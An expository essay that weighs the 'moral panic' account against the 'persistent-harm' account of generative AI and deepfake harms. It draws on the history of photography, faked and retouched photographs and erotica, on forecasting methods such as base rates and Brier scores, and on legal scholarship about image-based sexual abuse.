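# What past panics over photography, photo manipulation and erotica say about forecasts of generative AI harms

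## What is being compared, and how past cases inform a forecast

Synthetic media are images, video or sound that a generative AI model has made or altered. Since 2017, journalists, scholars and lawmakers have predicted many harms from them, including swayed elections, fraud, blackmail, fake nudes of real women and a general collapse of trust in video. Earlier ways of making and copying pictures prompted similar predictions, only some of which came true. The question is what someone judging the predictions about synthetic media can learn from that record.

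People who hold the moral panic account think public fear in past cases was out of proportion to the harm done, and expect the present alarm to pass too. Those who hold the persistent-harm account think the same groups suffer the same abuses under each new image technology, in greater volume as the cost falls.

Much of the argument concerns deepfakes, synthetic media that show a real, identifiable person doing or saying something they did not do or say. *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2025) traces the word to November 2017, when a Reddit user posted fabricated intimate content made by face-swapping. Usage has never settled. Liu and colleagues used a language model to sort 826 peer-reviewed papers and found no clear definition in 167. Of the other 659, about 95% covered deceptive uses and 17% covered any honest ones.

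However, Habgood-Coote (2023) points out in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* that requiring an intent to deceive would exclude some of the best-known deepfakes, such as the Tom Cruise and Barack Obama videos, whose makers did not mean to fool anyone. The definition above also leaves out intent because a woman shown in a pornographic deepfake has grounds for complaint even if no viewer believes it. Many people who make these videos openly enjoy using a fake to humiliate a famous woman, according to Smithsonian magazine's *What the History of ‘Spirit Photography’ Portends for the Future*.

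### How people make the pictures

Most current image generators are diffusion models. During training, developers add random noise to pictures and the model learns to reverse the process. To make a new picture, the program starts from noise and removes it step by step, with the user's written description guiding each step. Face-swapping programs only replace a face in an existing picture. An identity encoder reduces a person's face to a set of numbers that represent their identity. Another part of the program keeps the pose, expression and lighting of the face in the target picture, and the program redraws that face with the new identity. For video, it repeats this for every frame, and the hard part is keeping the result steady from one frame to the next.

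Faking a photograph in the nineteenth century took a studio, chemicals and patience. The Metropolitan Museum of Art's *First Major Exhibition Devoted to History of Manipulated Photography Before Digital Age* (2012) lists the usual methods: exposing one negative several times, printing from two or more negatives, montage, overpainting, and retouching by hand. To make a group portrait of high society in 1857, the photographer George Washington Wilson photographed the sitters one at a time, cut them out, arranged the cut-outs as a crowd and photographed the collage. Photoshop removed the need for chemicals, but skill still mattered. In the 2010s, people trained in photo editing or computer graphics still made most convincing fakes. *Deepfakes at Face Value* (2026) describes that limit as gone.

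Generating a realistic image now requires very little from the user. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews generators available up to 1 October 2026 and describes products in which the user types a sentence or uploads reference photographs, then asks for changes to the result. One Google model accepts fourteen reference images and keeps five people recognisable from picture to picture. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) reports that a single photograph can be enough for a convincing video of a real person. Users can also train a downloadable model on a particular face. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that this takes as few as 20 images, about 15 minutes and a consumer computer with a good graphics card, after which the user can generate images without going through a company. Two years before that study, Habgood-Coote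 wrote that deepfakes required large image sets, considerable computing power and a knowledge of the software's quirks. That was a fair description at the time, but any forecast that relied on those obstacles has lost its basis.

The pictures themselves are less clearly new in kind. Shirvani cites the researchers Britt Paris and Joan Donovan for the view that AI fakes are more computation-heavy versions of older cutting, editing and re-staging, and Hawkins and colleagues note that people were already making fake sexual images with Photoshop. But many more people can now make such images, and can make them more often. Making an abuse this much easier could multiply its victims without changing its nature, which is one reason two people can agree on the history and disagree about the forecast.

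### Three historical cases

One past case is photography without consent, starting in the 1880s. George Eastman put the first Kodak on sale in 1888. In 1902 New York's highest court ruled that there was no common-law right to privacy, and the state legislature responded in its next session by passing a narrow statute on the use of a person's likeness in advertising or trade. The dates come from Smithsonian magazine's *How the Rise of the Camera Launched a Fight*.

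Photographers had doctored their pictures since the 1840s, but the public controversy over faked and retouched photographs began with William Mumler of Boston. He started selling portraits with "ghosts" in them in 1862 and stood trial for fraud in New York in 1869. Digital retouching revived the controversy in the 1980s.

**Mass-printed erotica, from the 1850s.** London's trade centred on Holywell Street. The Obscene Publications Act of 1857 threatened pornographers with ruinous prison sentences, according to The Public Domain Review's *The Secret History of Holywell Street*. An English court set a legal test for obscenity in 1868.

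### Three outcomes, and two things to count

A predicted harm *persisted* if victims, police or courts still record it decades after the alarm. It *faded* if it never showed up clearly in the evidence, or if it ended without a remedy. It was *absorbed* if it remained possible but law, professional rules or viewers' habits limited it.

These labels apply to individual predictions, so one technology can have several. Advertisers of the Kodak era put strangers' faces on flour bags, and New York's statute gave later victims grounds to sue, so that harm might be labeled "absorbed". The camera also made it easy to put a woman's head on a nude body, and the same label would be hard to defend for that harm.

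It is hard to tell a harm that faded from one that was absorbed. People once feared, for example, that photo editing would ruin photographs as evidence. Habgood-Coote quotes the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who thinks no catastrophe followed because news photographers regard manipulation as unprofessional and punish it. If Lopes is right, the harm was absorbed, and the lesson for the next technology is to put professional rules in place. If viewers were never that easily fooled, the harm faded and the rules mattered less. A forecaster who calls both a "false alarm" loses the information that would help with the next case.

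Alarm and harm also need separate counts, because they may not rise and fall together. One could measure alarm in newspaper articles, sermons and bills before parliament, and harm in victims and court cases. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* draws on research into "privacy panic cycles", in which public concern about a device, from early portable cameras to drones, rises and then subsides as people get used to it. Harm can continue after a device becomes familiar. In 1888, an anti-obscenity campaigner had a photographer arrested for selling pictures of women's heads on naked bodies. By the early 2020s, cameras had become ordinary, but well over 90% of deepfake videos put someone's face, usually a woman's, into a pornographic scene, according to an estimate in Smithsonian magazine's article on spirit photography.

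Forecasts can also exaggerate harm. After Mumler's trial a New York newspaper asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" In 1985 the cover of *Whole Earth Review* announced the end of photography as evidence of anything, and in 2018 several magazine articles said much the same of video. Habgood-Coote, who collects these episodes, argues that photographs were never as trustworthy as the alarmed writers supposed, and that people kept learning from them anyway.

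People can also be very alarmed about the wrong thing. Much of the early worry about deepfakes was about elections and diplomacy, though nearly all the videos at the time were pornographic.

The end of a panic does not show that the technology was harmless, because people may have stopped worrying out of lost interest rather than because they had an answer. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, examines concerns about novels, radio and smartphones, and concludes that the large research investments that follow such concerns are often inefficient and ineffective.

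### From past cases to a probability

To estimate a probability from past cases, a forecaster first chooses a reference class, the set of cases similar enough to the new one to base a forecast on. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, advises that the cases be meaningfully analogous to the event being forecast, though they need not come from the same category. The base rate is the share of cases in that class in which the outcome occurred. Suppose someone collects twenty past predictions that a new picture technology would bring a particular abuse, and finds that the abuse persisted in eight. The base rate of persistence is 40%, so the forecaster starts there for a twenty-first case and adjusts up or down based on what is known about that case.

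A forecast depends heavily on which class of past cases it draws on. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* gives an example from outside photography. Eleven events since 1500 have killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a base rate of about 2% a year, but raising the threshold to 10% of the population lowers the rate to 0.2%. The same thing happens with pictures, though less visibly. Someone who counts every newspaper scare about a new medium will probably find that few led to lasting harm, while someone who counts only the occasions on which identifiable people had already complained of a specific abuse will probably find that most did. People who hold the moral panic account tend to use the wide class, and people who hold the persistent-harm account tend to use the narrow one. Much of their disagreement about AI therefore comes from this choice, before either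 side looks at an AI-made image.

*Please someone make a dataset of supposed cases of tech*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, reports that its writer asked several people in AI safety for a dataset of past predictions of doom from new technology and found none. Lists made from memory are likely to overrepresent false alarms, since people like to retell scares that came to nothing and seldom describe warnings that proved right as panics. Three cases, each scored as harm or no harm, can only yield a base rate of 0, a third, two thirds or 1. Splitting each case into its separate predictions gives more to count, but predictions about the same camera in the same decade are hardly independent.

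A standing objection is that the present differs too much from the past for base rates to apply. Pictures now take less money and skill to make, which gives the objection some force, but mostly as a reason to expect more of an existing kind of abuse.

### Checking the forecasts afterwards

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the forecast events happen. A forecaster who makes ten predictions at 70% is perfectly calibrated on them if seven come true, and overconfident if only four do.

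The Brier score measures something slightly different, the average squared gap between each forecast and its outcome, with the outcome written as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. Seven of the ten events happened, and each of those adds (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 to the total, while each of the other three adds (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. The total is 7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49 = 2.1, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.21. If only four had happened, the score would have been 0.33. Other people forecasting the original ten events, of which seven happened, would have scored as follows.

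| Forecasts | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% for all ten | Yes | 0.21 |
| 50% for all ten | No | 0.25 |
| 100% for all ten | No, overconfident | 0.30 |
| 90% for the seven that happened, 20% for the three that did not | No, too cautious | 0.019 |

The bottom row has by far the best score but is still miscalibrated, because everything given 90% happened and nothing given 20% did. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) makes the general point that a lower calibration error need not mean a lower Brier score. Scoring on calibration alone would reward the person who says 70% every time and cannot tell one case from another.

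The score began with weather forecasts. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) scored ten forecasts of rain, which fell on three of the occasions. His version adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2, twice the scale used here. On the scale used here, his forecaster scored about 0.095, and a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21. Brier also checked calibration in a longer series of 85 forecasts and found that rain fell on only half of the occasions when the forecaster had put its chance at 80% or more.

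His comparison with the constant forecast also works for other subjects, where a forecaster should do better than someone who knows only the base rate. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) applied this test to language models that had to predict whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. About 75% were, and a base-rate forecast scored 0.193. Three of the models did better, scoring between 0.101 and 0.130, although on average they underestimated the chance of completion. A fourth, DeepSeek, gave a probability of exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials and scored 0.223, worse than the base-rate forecast.

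Comparing scores across different sets of questions is risky. As *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains, a forecaster who always gives the correct base rate *b* can expect a score of *b*(1 − *b*). That is 0.25 for coin tosses but only 0.0475 for events that happen one time in twenty. Someone who gives each of a hundred alarming predictions a probability of zero will score 0.05 if five of them come true. That looks much better than the 0.21 above, but it takes no skill. The moral panic account and the persistent-harm account therefore have to be compared on the same list of predictions. The score also treats dismissing a harm that arrives as no worse than predicting one that never does, and a person who ends up in a fake nude may reasonably think those two mistakes unequal.

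## The case for treating the alarm as a moral panic

The moral panic account takes its name from the theory in Cohen's *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), which studied how Britain reacted to clashes in seaside towns between two rival youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers. Sociologists have since applied his model to drugs, horror videos, single mothers and asylum seekers, and more recently to AI.

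### Cohen's stages and the five criteria

In Cohen's model, people come to see a person, a group or an event as a threat to society's values. Newspapers simplify and exaggerate the threat. Editors, bishops and politicians condemn it, and recognised experts offer diagnoses and solutions. The authorities devise a way of coping or, more often, fall back on an old one. The problem then disappears, drops out of sight or gets worse. Cohen called the people who come to embody the threat "folk devils".

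Cohen's new introduction, written in 2002, includes a case involving pictures. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Liverpool killed a two-year-old, James Bulger. The trial judge remarked that violent videos might be part of the explanation, and newspapers focused on *Child's Play 3*, a horror film that the father of one of the boys had supposedly rented. *The Sun* staged a public burning of horror videos, and Scotland's largest video chain burned its copies of the film. Four months later a senior police inspector reported that checks on the families' homes and rental records had found neither that film nor anything like it. Cohen objects that people in a panic base a theory on too few cases and then act on it too broadly.

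In 1994 the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda reduced the model to five criteria, which Cohen also uses in his later introduction. Concern is heightened worry about a group or its behaviour. Hostility is moral outrage at the folk devils. Consensus is wide, though not necessarily total, agreement that the threat is serious and somebody should act. Disproportion means the worry exceeds what a realistic appraisal of the harm would support. Volatility means the worry erupts suddenly and may subside just as fast. A well-founded alarm would also involve concern, hostility and consensus, so the case for calling something a panic depends mainly on disproportion and volatility.

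### Why the panics repeat

Cohen thought reactions to each new medium were "utterly repetitive and predictable". Orben tries to explain the repetition with a cycle of four stages.

In the first stage, panic creation, a technology spreads quickly and people assume it will change society in ways nobody can control. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million in 1940. In 1941 the pediatrician Mary Preston, who had studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16, reported that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film, and compared these children to alcoholics. In the second stage, politicians take up the worry and ask scientists to find answers. This is easy for the politicians and makes them look like defenders of children. Orben's example is the American campaign against comic books in the 1950s. The psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comics for juvenile delinquency,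 and Senator Estes Kefauver made a name for himself by investigating them.

The third stage is "wheel reinvention". Researchers have no general theory of how media affect people, so they start again with each new technology. They first ask whether the whole technology harms all children, and only gradually move on to which children, which content and which kind of use. In the fourth stage, their answers arrive too late to guide policy, a newer technology attracts attention, and the cycle restarts. Orben finds that evidence did not settle the concern about radio, comics, television, video games or social media. For instance, research published in 1961 found that television did not make children more aggressive, but this did little to reassure television's critics.

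Orben still expects that someone will sooner or later invent a technology that does serious damage, and she wants research that would catch it. In 2025 she and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University published an article on this problem in *Science*. According to the University of Cambridge, where Orben works, they argue that technology companies leave safety research to poorly funded outsiders, obstruct access to the data, and then cite the lack of hard evidence when governments propose rules. They suggest public registries where people can report harms, and a standard of "minimum viable evidence" for testing remedies early, with a lower threshold for companies that obstruct research. For forecasters, this means that a lack of proven harm in a technology's first few years is weak evidence that it is harmless.

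### The Photoshop argument

In January 2019, Jeffrey Westling, then a policy associate at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compared the alarm over deepfakes to past false alarms. His argument, in Techdirt's *Deep Fakes*, starts with the release of Adobe Photoshop in 1990. That year, *Newsweek* predicted in "When Photographs Lie" that governments with something to hide would no longer have to worry about photographers.

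Westling thinks the crisis never came because people learned. In 1994 *Time* darkened O.J. Simpson's mugshot for its cover, while *Newsweek*, displayed beside it in supermarkets, printed the unaltered picture. The outcry taught many people what editing software could do. Readers began to judge a picture partly by who had published it, and publishers responded by protecting their reputations. In 2003, for example, the *Los Angeles Times* quickly fired a journalist who had altered photographs from Iraq. Westling says none of this required a major law. He expected deepfakes to follow the same course, with crude fakes made on phones teaching viewers that good ones existed. Two months later, Westling and Duan (2019) came close to making a checkable forecast. They wrote that the harms would be "substantially diminished" as society became more aware of the videos, and that lawmakers should not rush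 to make internet companies liable.

Westling conceded two differences from Photoshop. Anyone with a smartphone could make a deepfake, and the internet would spread it much faster than magazines had spread doctored photographs. A third difference appeared within months. His January article relied partly on the technology being "far from flawless", with visible errors that would alert viewers. By June, his written statement to a committee of the US House of Representatives, *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and Deepfakes* (Westling, 2019), described fakes that were almost indistinguishable from genuine recordings. Viewers can still adapt by asking who published a video, but looking for mistakes in it is much less likely to help.

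### Why more fakes need not mean more people deceived

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that people get better at spotting fakes. They address fears that generative AI will produce more misinformation, better misinformation, and misinformation tailored to each reader.

On quantity, they argue that demand limits how many false stories people read. False stories are already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user reads very few. Most are read by a small group of very active users who have low trust in institutions or are strongly partisan. These people can already find all the false stories they want, and a larger supply would not increase the attention anyone has for them.

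Higher-quality fakes may make little difference. Photoshop has let people make convincing fakes for decades, and those who don't bother may have reasons, since a polished picture can look less authentic than a rough one. Most people also get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets and would never see the improved fakes. Journalists can use the same tools to improve accurate reporting. Because accurate material is much more common, Simon and his co-authors estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to shift the overall balance toward misleading content. For example, if 2 of every 100 items a person reads are misleading, making the 98 accurate items 1% more convincing offsets making the two misleading ones 49% more convincing, since 98 × 1 = 2 × 49.

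AI may help someone tailor a message to a particular reader, but it does not make the message cheaper to deliver, and studies of targeted political advertising mostly find small effects.

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) gave more evidence that persuasion is hard. A pooled analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, zero effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. When researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US election, they found no effect on turnout, polarisation or how people felt about the candidates. An eight-month online campaign aimed at two million persuadable voters changed turnout only slightly. Simon and Altay concluded that the feared effects on the 2024 elections had not appeared.

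They also place the alarm itself in Orben's cycle. They list six things that fed it:

- commercial and academic interest in making AI sound powerful
- the prominence of computer scientists in debates about politics
- the attention that bold claims attract
- political gain
- a sense that rules must come before the technology sets hard
- the real experience of people who have watched others use digital tools against them in fragile democracies

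The last two are reasonable grounds for worry, and Simon and Altay treat them as such.

Some experiments count against the argument about quality. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, cites a study of 27,000 people in 27 countries who found AI-generated fake news more believable than human-written fake news and were more willing to share it. Pictures may be different. The Social Science Research Council summarises a pooled analysis of 24 publications with 33,801 participants, in which newer studies found AI-written text more credible, while scepticism about visual fakes, including deepfakes, had grown. The finding on pictures is roughly what Westling predicted, though people who doubt fake videos may also start to doubt real ones. Neither result tests the argument about quantity, because an experiment shows fakes to people who might never have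 come across them otherwise.

### Four forecasts

The theory and its applications to synthetic media yield four forecasts that events can confirm or contradict.

1. Alarm will exceed measured harm. Warnings, news stories and bills will describe more damage than counts of incidents and victims support. The forecast fails if those counts reach the level of the warnings.

2. Alarm will fall whatever the evidence says. Cohen calls the idea of a permanent moral panic an oxymoron, and offers boredom, changing fashion, campaigners who cry wolf too often and plain familiarity as reasons why panics end, while admitting that the list began as guesswork. Orben adds the arrival of a newer technology. The clearest confirmation would be coverage that drops while recorded harm is rising. Simon and Altay's count of stories from about 1,500 English-language outlets shows that the share mentioning AI, elections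 and threat together rose from 2022 and had begun to decline by May 2025. That fits the forecast, but it would also fit a press that had looked at the 2024 results and revised its opinion.

3. Laws passed in alarm will be broad and will miss the real injury. American legislators restricted the contents of comic books, and teenage aggression went on being a problem. Simon and Altay fear that sweeping rules against AI misinformation could restrict legitimate political speech and still do little for elections. A narrow law that victims actually use would count against this forecast.

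4. The feared mass effect will not arrive. Synthetic media will not swing national elections or destroy the public's ability to tell true from false. Strong, measurable effects of that kind would refute the forecast, though Simon and Altay accept that subtler ones could escape notice.

### Panic and harm are separate questions

Only the fourth forecast is directly about harm, and it does not come from Cohen's theory, which explains why people react as they do. Calling something a moral panic, he wrote in 2002, "does not imply that this something does not exist". One of the purest panics he knew was the story of satanic cults abusing children, which spread in the 1980s and built on the "very real phenomenon" of childhood sexual abuse. He also found the opposite failure, in which children in residential homes complained of serious abuse for years and officials disbelieved them or covered it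 up.

Cohen also explains why some serious wrongs never set off a panic. The murder of the black teenager Stephen Lawrence in London in 1993 had most of the elements of one, but attention focused on the police, who were too powerful to be easily cast as folk devils, and many in the majority did not identify with the victim. Anyone using his theory should therefore expect too little alarm about some harms and too much about others.

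The point can be put in terms of odds:

odds of harm, given alarm = prior odds of harm × P(alarm if harmful) / P(alarm if harmless)

If Orben is right that nearly every popular new medium causes alarm, both probabilities on the right are close to 1, and so is their ratio. A forecaster then has almost no reason to raise the base rate because of the alarm, or to lower it on the grounds that people always panic.

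The fourth forecast therefore needs an added premise, and its defenders offer two. One, from Simon, Altay and Mercier, is that demand and attention limit what misinformation can do. The evidence for this is good for political information in wealthy democracies, where most of it comes from, but they say that things may be worse elsewhere. They also name sexual deepfakes, identity theft and scams as problems that exaggerated warnings about misinformation could overshadow. Limits on mass persuasion don't protect against scams, which don't need a mass audience. In January 2024, according to the survey of security threats, criminals used AI-generated participants in a video conference to obtain $25 million from the engineering firm Arup.

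Westling assumes that society adapts. In his account, people learned about photo editing from the outcry over the Simpson cover, and he expected outrage over pornographic deepfakes to have the same effect. If adaptation works this way, alarm helps bring it about, which makes it harder to call the alarm excessive. Simon and Altay similarly acknowledge that exaggerated worries may have helped produce the good outcome, and that overreacting may on average do less harm than underreacting. A harm that was avoided because people were warned should therefore be classed as "absorbed" rather than "faded".

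The adaptation Westling describes protects viewers but does little for the woman in a pornographic deepfake, whose complaint doesn't depend on anyone being fooled. Orben's history has the same limitation. Parents and politicians worried about what radio, comics, television and games did to the children who used them, whereas the person hurt by a sexual deepfake may never have used the software. A base rate drawn from those episodes is therefore much more useful for predicting effects on audiences than effects on the people in the pictures.

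### Measuring disproportion

Calling alarm a moral panic implies that it is out of proportion to the harm, and several sociologists deny that anyone can compare the two. In *Moral Panics and Disproportionality*, Goode (2008) replies with the case of LSD in the 1960s. In 1966 the head of a New Jersey drug commission called the drug a greater threat to the country than the Vietnam War. In 1967 *Science* published a weak study which reported that LSD damaged chromosomes, and the news spread across the country. A careful refutation in 1971 got far less attention. Goode also points out that his critics contradict themselves. They say nobody can compare concern with harm, but they also say concern about LSD was a reasonable response to the harm, which is itself a comparison.

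That reply works against those critics, but it does not give a way to measure disproportion. Goode's list of clues includes horror stories that prove false, rare outcomes presented as typical, and words such as "epidemic" and "unprecedented". These clues show how people are talking, and people facing a real epidemic would call it an epidemic too. Goode says that disproportion does not make the activity harmless.

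Cohen argues that elementary social science can show when an alarm is exaggerated. If about 200 people a year make false asylum claims, for example, a newspaper that describes a country flooded with bogus refugees is wrong. He admits that symbolic harm is hard to count this way, and that sociologists choose which panics to expose while presenting the choice as neutral.

Counts of this kind exist for synthetic media, but they are incomplete. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, compared AI-made posts with other misleading posts among 91,452 that X users had flagged through Community Notes, and found that the AI-made ones were more often about entertainment. A claim of disproportion needs this sort of comparison, but this one covers a single platform and only the posts that somebody noticed. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*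 (2026) reports that AI accounts for a growing share of the misinformation that the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact monitors, and that many kinds of fake are getting harder to detect. A low count from 2023 or 2024 may therefore be out of date, and a current one may be too low. Fact-checkers also look for false claims made in public, so they are unlikely to find a fake nude passed around a school. If nobody counts a type of harm, the first forecast will look correct about it however many people suffer it.

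### Warnings from the companies that build AI

In November 2026, Luccioni and LaCroix argued in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that the alarm about AI in general is a moral panic, but an inverted one. In Cohen's model, the people who sound the alarm are not involved in the thing they fear, but Luccioni and LaCroix say the main people warning of an AI catastrophe are chief executives, chief scientists and investors at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In their account, the panic also targets an imagined, almost human machine rather than a marginalised group. The two think the warnings serve the companies, because a product that might end civilisation must be powerful, and because talk of future disaster draws attention from present harms such as pollution, surveillance and the taking of artists' work.

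The argument about motives has some force, and Simon and Altay make a milder version of it. But it cannot settle whether the warnings are true, since a company may profit from a correct warning. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves note that some of the field's most respected researchers issued the same warnings and thousands of people signed open letters asking for a pause. This makes it harder to treat the alarm as a sales technique.

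Fear of a runaway machine may not be a moral panic by Goode's or Cohen's standards, even if it is exaggerated. Goode finds it difficult to imagine a moral panic without a folk devil, and Cohen excluded the scare over mad cow disease because people treated it as mainly a technical risk. Defenders of the panic account can answer that Orben's cycle needs no folk devil, only a new technology, worried people and politicians who see an advantage.

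The alarm about deepfakes is closer to Cohen's original pattern. Many of the early warnings came from journalists, scholars and legislators, and the makers of fake pornography were obvious folk devils, although they were doing what people accused them of.

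## The case that the same harms persist with each new technology

People who argue that the same harms persist start with the people in the pictures. A New York photographer was selling fake nudes of society women in 1888, and people now use better tools to make fake nudes of classmates and members of Congress. Several legal scholars base an argument on this continuity, though they differ over what has continued.

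### Three versions of the claim

Writing in The Conversation about an app that put anyone's face into a pornographic video, the legal historian Jessica Lake argued that the inclination to abuse women through their pictures persists as the tools change, and that the problem will "evolve or mutate with each new technology". She blames men's sense of entitlement to women's bodies, which they act on out of spite or for revenge, gratification or money. In her account, technology makes this easier. Photographers were already misusing women's portraits when the cheap, easily hidden Kodak appeared, and she finds that the abuse then intensified.

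Much of her evidence comes from lawsuits, which she studied for her book *The Face That Launched a Thousand Lawsuits* (2016). In the Monash University podcast *The Scarlet Letter* (2017), she said that women were most of the people suing over pictures of themselves, though not most American litigants at the time. She called what they won a "consolation prize". Photographers got copyright, a strong right, while the people they photographed got a narrower right to privacy.

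Danielle Citron, an American law professor, considers more victims and starts her account before the camera. In *Sexual Privacy* (2019), she defines the term as the norms that govern who may see or know about a person's body, sexuality, gender and intimate life. Slaveholders violated those norms when they made enslaved people undress for inspection. Present-day violations include hidden cameras, photographs taken up women's skirts, nude pictures posted without consent, and sextortion, in which someone threatens to release intimate pictures unless the victim supplies more. Citron adds deepfake sex videos, which do not show the victim's real body but give her a sexual identity she did not choose and display it to strangers. Women, nonwhite people, sexual minorities and minors suffer most of these abuses. Citron thinks lawmakers underestimate the total harm because they deal with one abuse at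 a time.

The British law professors Clare McGlynn and Erika Rackley want a single name for all of it. McGlynn and Rackley (2017), in *Image-based sexual abuse*, apply that phrase to making or sharing private sexual images without consent. The same year, McGlynn, Rackley and Houghton (2017), in *Beyond ‘Revenge Porn’*, described these abuses as a continuum, an idea they took from Liz Kelly's 1988 work on sexual violence. Kelly used the word in two senses. Acts on a continuum shade into one another without clear borders, and they have a basic character in common. McGlynn and colleagues find that character in five features:

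- the pictures are sexual
- most perpetrators are men and most victims women
- the harassment that follows is itself sexual
- the abuse violates the victim's dignity, sexual autonomy and freedom of sexual expression
- politicians, police and the press play it down

They also place image-based abuse on a continuum with physical sexual assault, since many victims describe the two in similar terms.

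Their article came out in March 2017, eight months before a Reddit user gave deepfakes their name. It already covered what they called "sexualised photoshopping", and they made the category broad because they expected methods to keep changing. Deepfakes fitted the category without any change to it, which is better evidence of continuity than if the category had been drawn up after deepfakes appeared. McGlynn has since applied the idea to AI. In *The ‘new voyeurism’*, McGlynn and Toparlak (2025) argue that creating a sexual deepfake, which shows a real person naked or in a sexual act without their consent, should be a crime.

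### The argument by premises

Put together, these writers' work supports an argument with three premises and a conclusion.

1. Some people want to humiliate, extort, silence or make money from others through sexual pictures, and this changes little from one generation to the next.
2. Each new technology reduces the money, time and skill they need.
3. Victims have no quick remedy, so abusers risk little.
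4. Therefore the number of abusive pictures rises, and the people in them belong to the same groups as before.

The motives for this abuse don't depend on a particular technology, as Citron's example of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub illustrates. After Ayyub wrote about corruption in Hindu nationalist politics, thousands of people shared a fake pornographic video of her. Others circulated her address and phone number and threatened her with gang rape, and one told her that this was what happened to people who wrote lies about Narendra Modi, India's prime minister. McGlynn and colleagues also describe perpetrators who want notoriety, money or a bond with their friends.

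The best documented part of the argument is that fake sexual images have become easier to make. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) compares two episodes. In December 2017 Reddit users made dozens of fake nudes of famous women with a face-swapping program, and in December 2025 X users made thousands of sexualised pictures of women and girls with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Nudification tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, now need only one picture and a few minutes.

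Citron describes how little help Noelle Martin got. She was an eighteen-year-old Australian student when strangers put her face into pornographic pictures and later videos. The police told her they could do nothing, and the operator of one site offered to remove a video if she sent him nude photographs. Authorities seem to respond more readily when a victim is famous. McGlynn (2026) complains in *Elon Musk's Grok must stop facilitating abuse* that Grok's pictures of women had circulated for weeks before Ofcom, the British media regulator, announced "urgent contact" with xAI. By then somebody had asked Grok for a picture of the Princess of Wales in a bikini.

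The same kinds of people remain victims mainly because abusers choose to target them, but the tools can contribute. Ding and colleagues cite a study of DeepNude, a 2019 nudification tool that could not produce pictures of men because its maker had trained it only on pictures of women.

### Four forecasts

The argument yields forecasts that events can contradict, provided that someone states them strictly enough.

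1. The harm will recur. Every widely used new way of making pictures will bring sexual abuse of the people in them. One case is too easy a test, since somebody somewhere will misuse anything. The forecast should require that victims, police or courts record the abuse year after year, and it fails if a technology spreads widely without such a record.

2. The victims will belong to the same groups. Here the wording matters a great deal. Women, nonwhite people, sexual minorities and minors together make up well over half the American population, so finding that most victims come from Citron's list would show nothing. The useful comparison is between a group's risk and everyone else's. In research that Citron cites, 2% of American internet users said someone had posted a nude photograph of them, but the figure for lesbian, gay and bisexual users was 7%. Lake's version, which concerns women, is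 easier to refute. Citron mentions a man who tricked 155 boys into sending him nude photographs and then extorted more, which fits her own list but not Lake's.

3. Volume will rise as cost falls. The forecast fails if tools become cheaper and easier while the number of victims stays level, as long as people have not simply stopped reporting.

4. Legal remedies will come late and cover only part of the harm. South Carolina became the last American state to ban the sharing of real intimate pictures without consent only in 2025, according to the Harvard Gazette's *How AI deepfakes have skirted revenge porn laws* (2026), and by then AI-made pictures had raised questions those laws did not settle. In 2016 a British minister declined to extend the English law to altered images on the ground that they could not do the same degree of harm. By the time of the Grok episode it was illegal in Britain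 to share a fake intimate picture, but the domestic-abuse charity Refuge called conviction rates "woefully low", and a law against creating one had passed but was not yet in force.

Almost any law looks late to someone already harmed, so this last forecast needs a deadline. A fair one might be a usable offence within two or three years of the first recorded victims. Scotland met it comfortably, because its 2016 act on intimate images already covered digitally altered ones. Meeting the deadline does not show how much the act has helped Scottish victims.

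The forecasts of the persistent-harm and panic accounts conflict less than the names suggest. Public alarm can subside while the number of victims grows, and a law can be both too broad and too late. Proponents of the two accounts disagree mainly about whether recorded harm will reach the level of the warnings. The persistent-harm argument includes no forecast about elections, because its premises don't concern voters. Someone who judged the whole alarm by its early focus on politics could call it a panic and still accept everything Lake says.

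### Habgood-Coote's alternative

In the 1920s the *New York Evening Graphic* printed staged composite pictures, often sexualised ones of women, which Habgood-Coote treats as a forerunner of deepfake pornography. He therefore thinks it is misleading to call deepfakes an unprecedented threat. People who believe the threat is new and technical look for a technical answer, usually software that detects fakes. He thinks the cause is social and lies in who makes which pictures, what others let them get away with, and whom a society is used to degrading.

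He thinks sexual deepfakes, for example, do their damage by spreading contempt for women, whom they treat as interchangeable faces and bodies. A perfect detector would label such a video as fake but would not prevent that harm. Like Citron, he expects the worst effects of deepfakes to fall on minority and marginalised groups.

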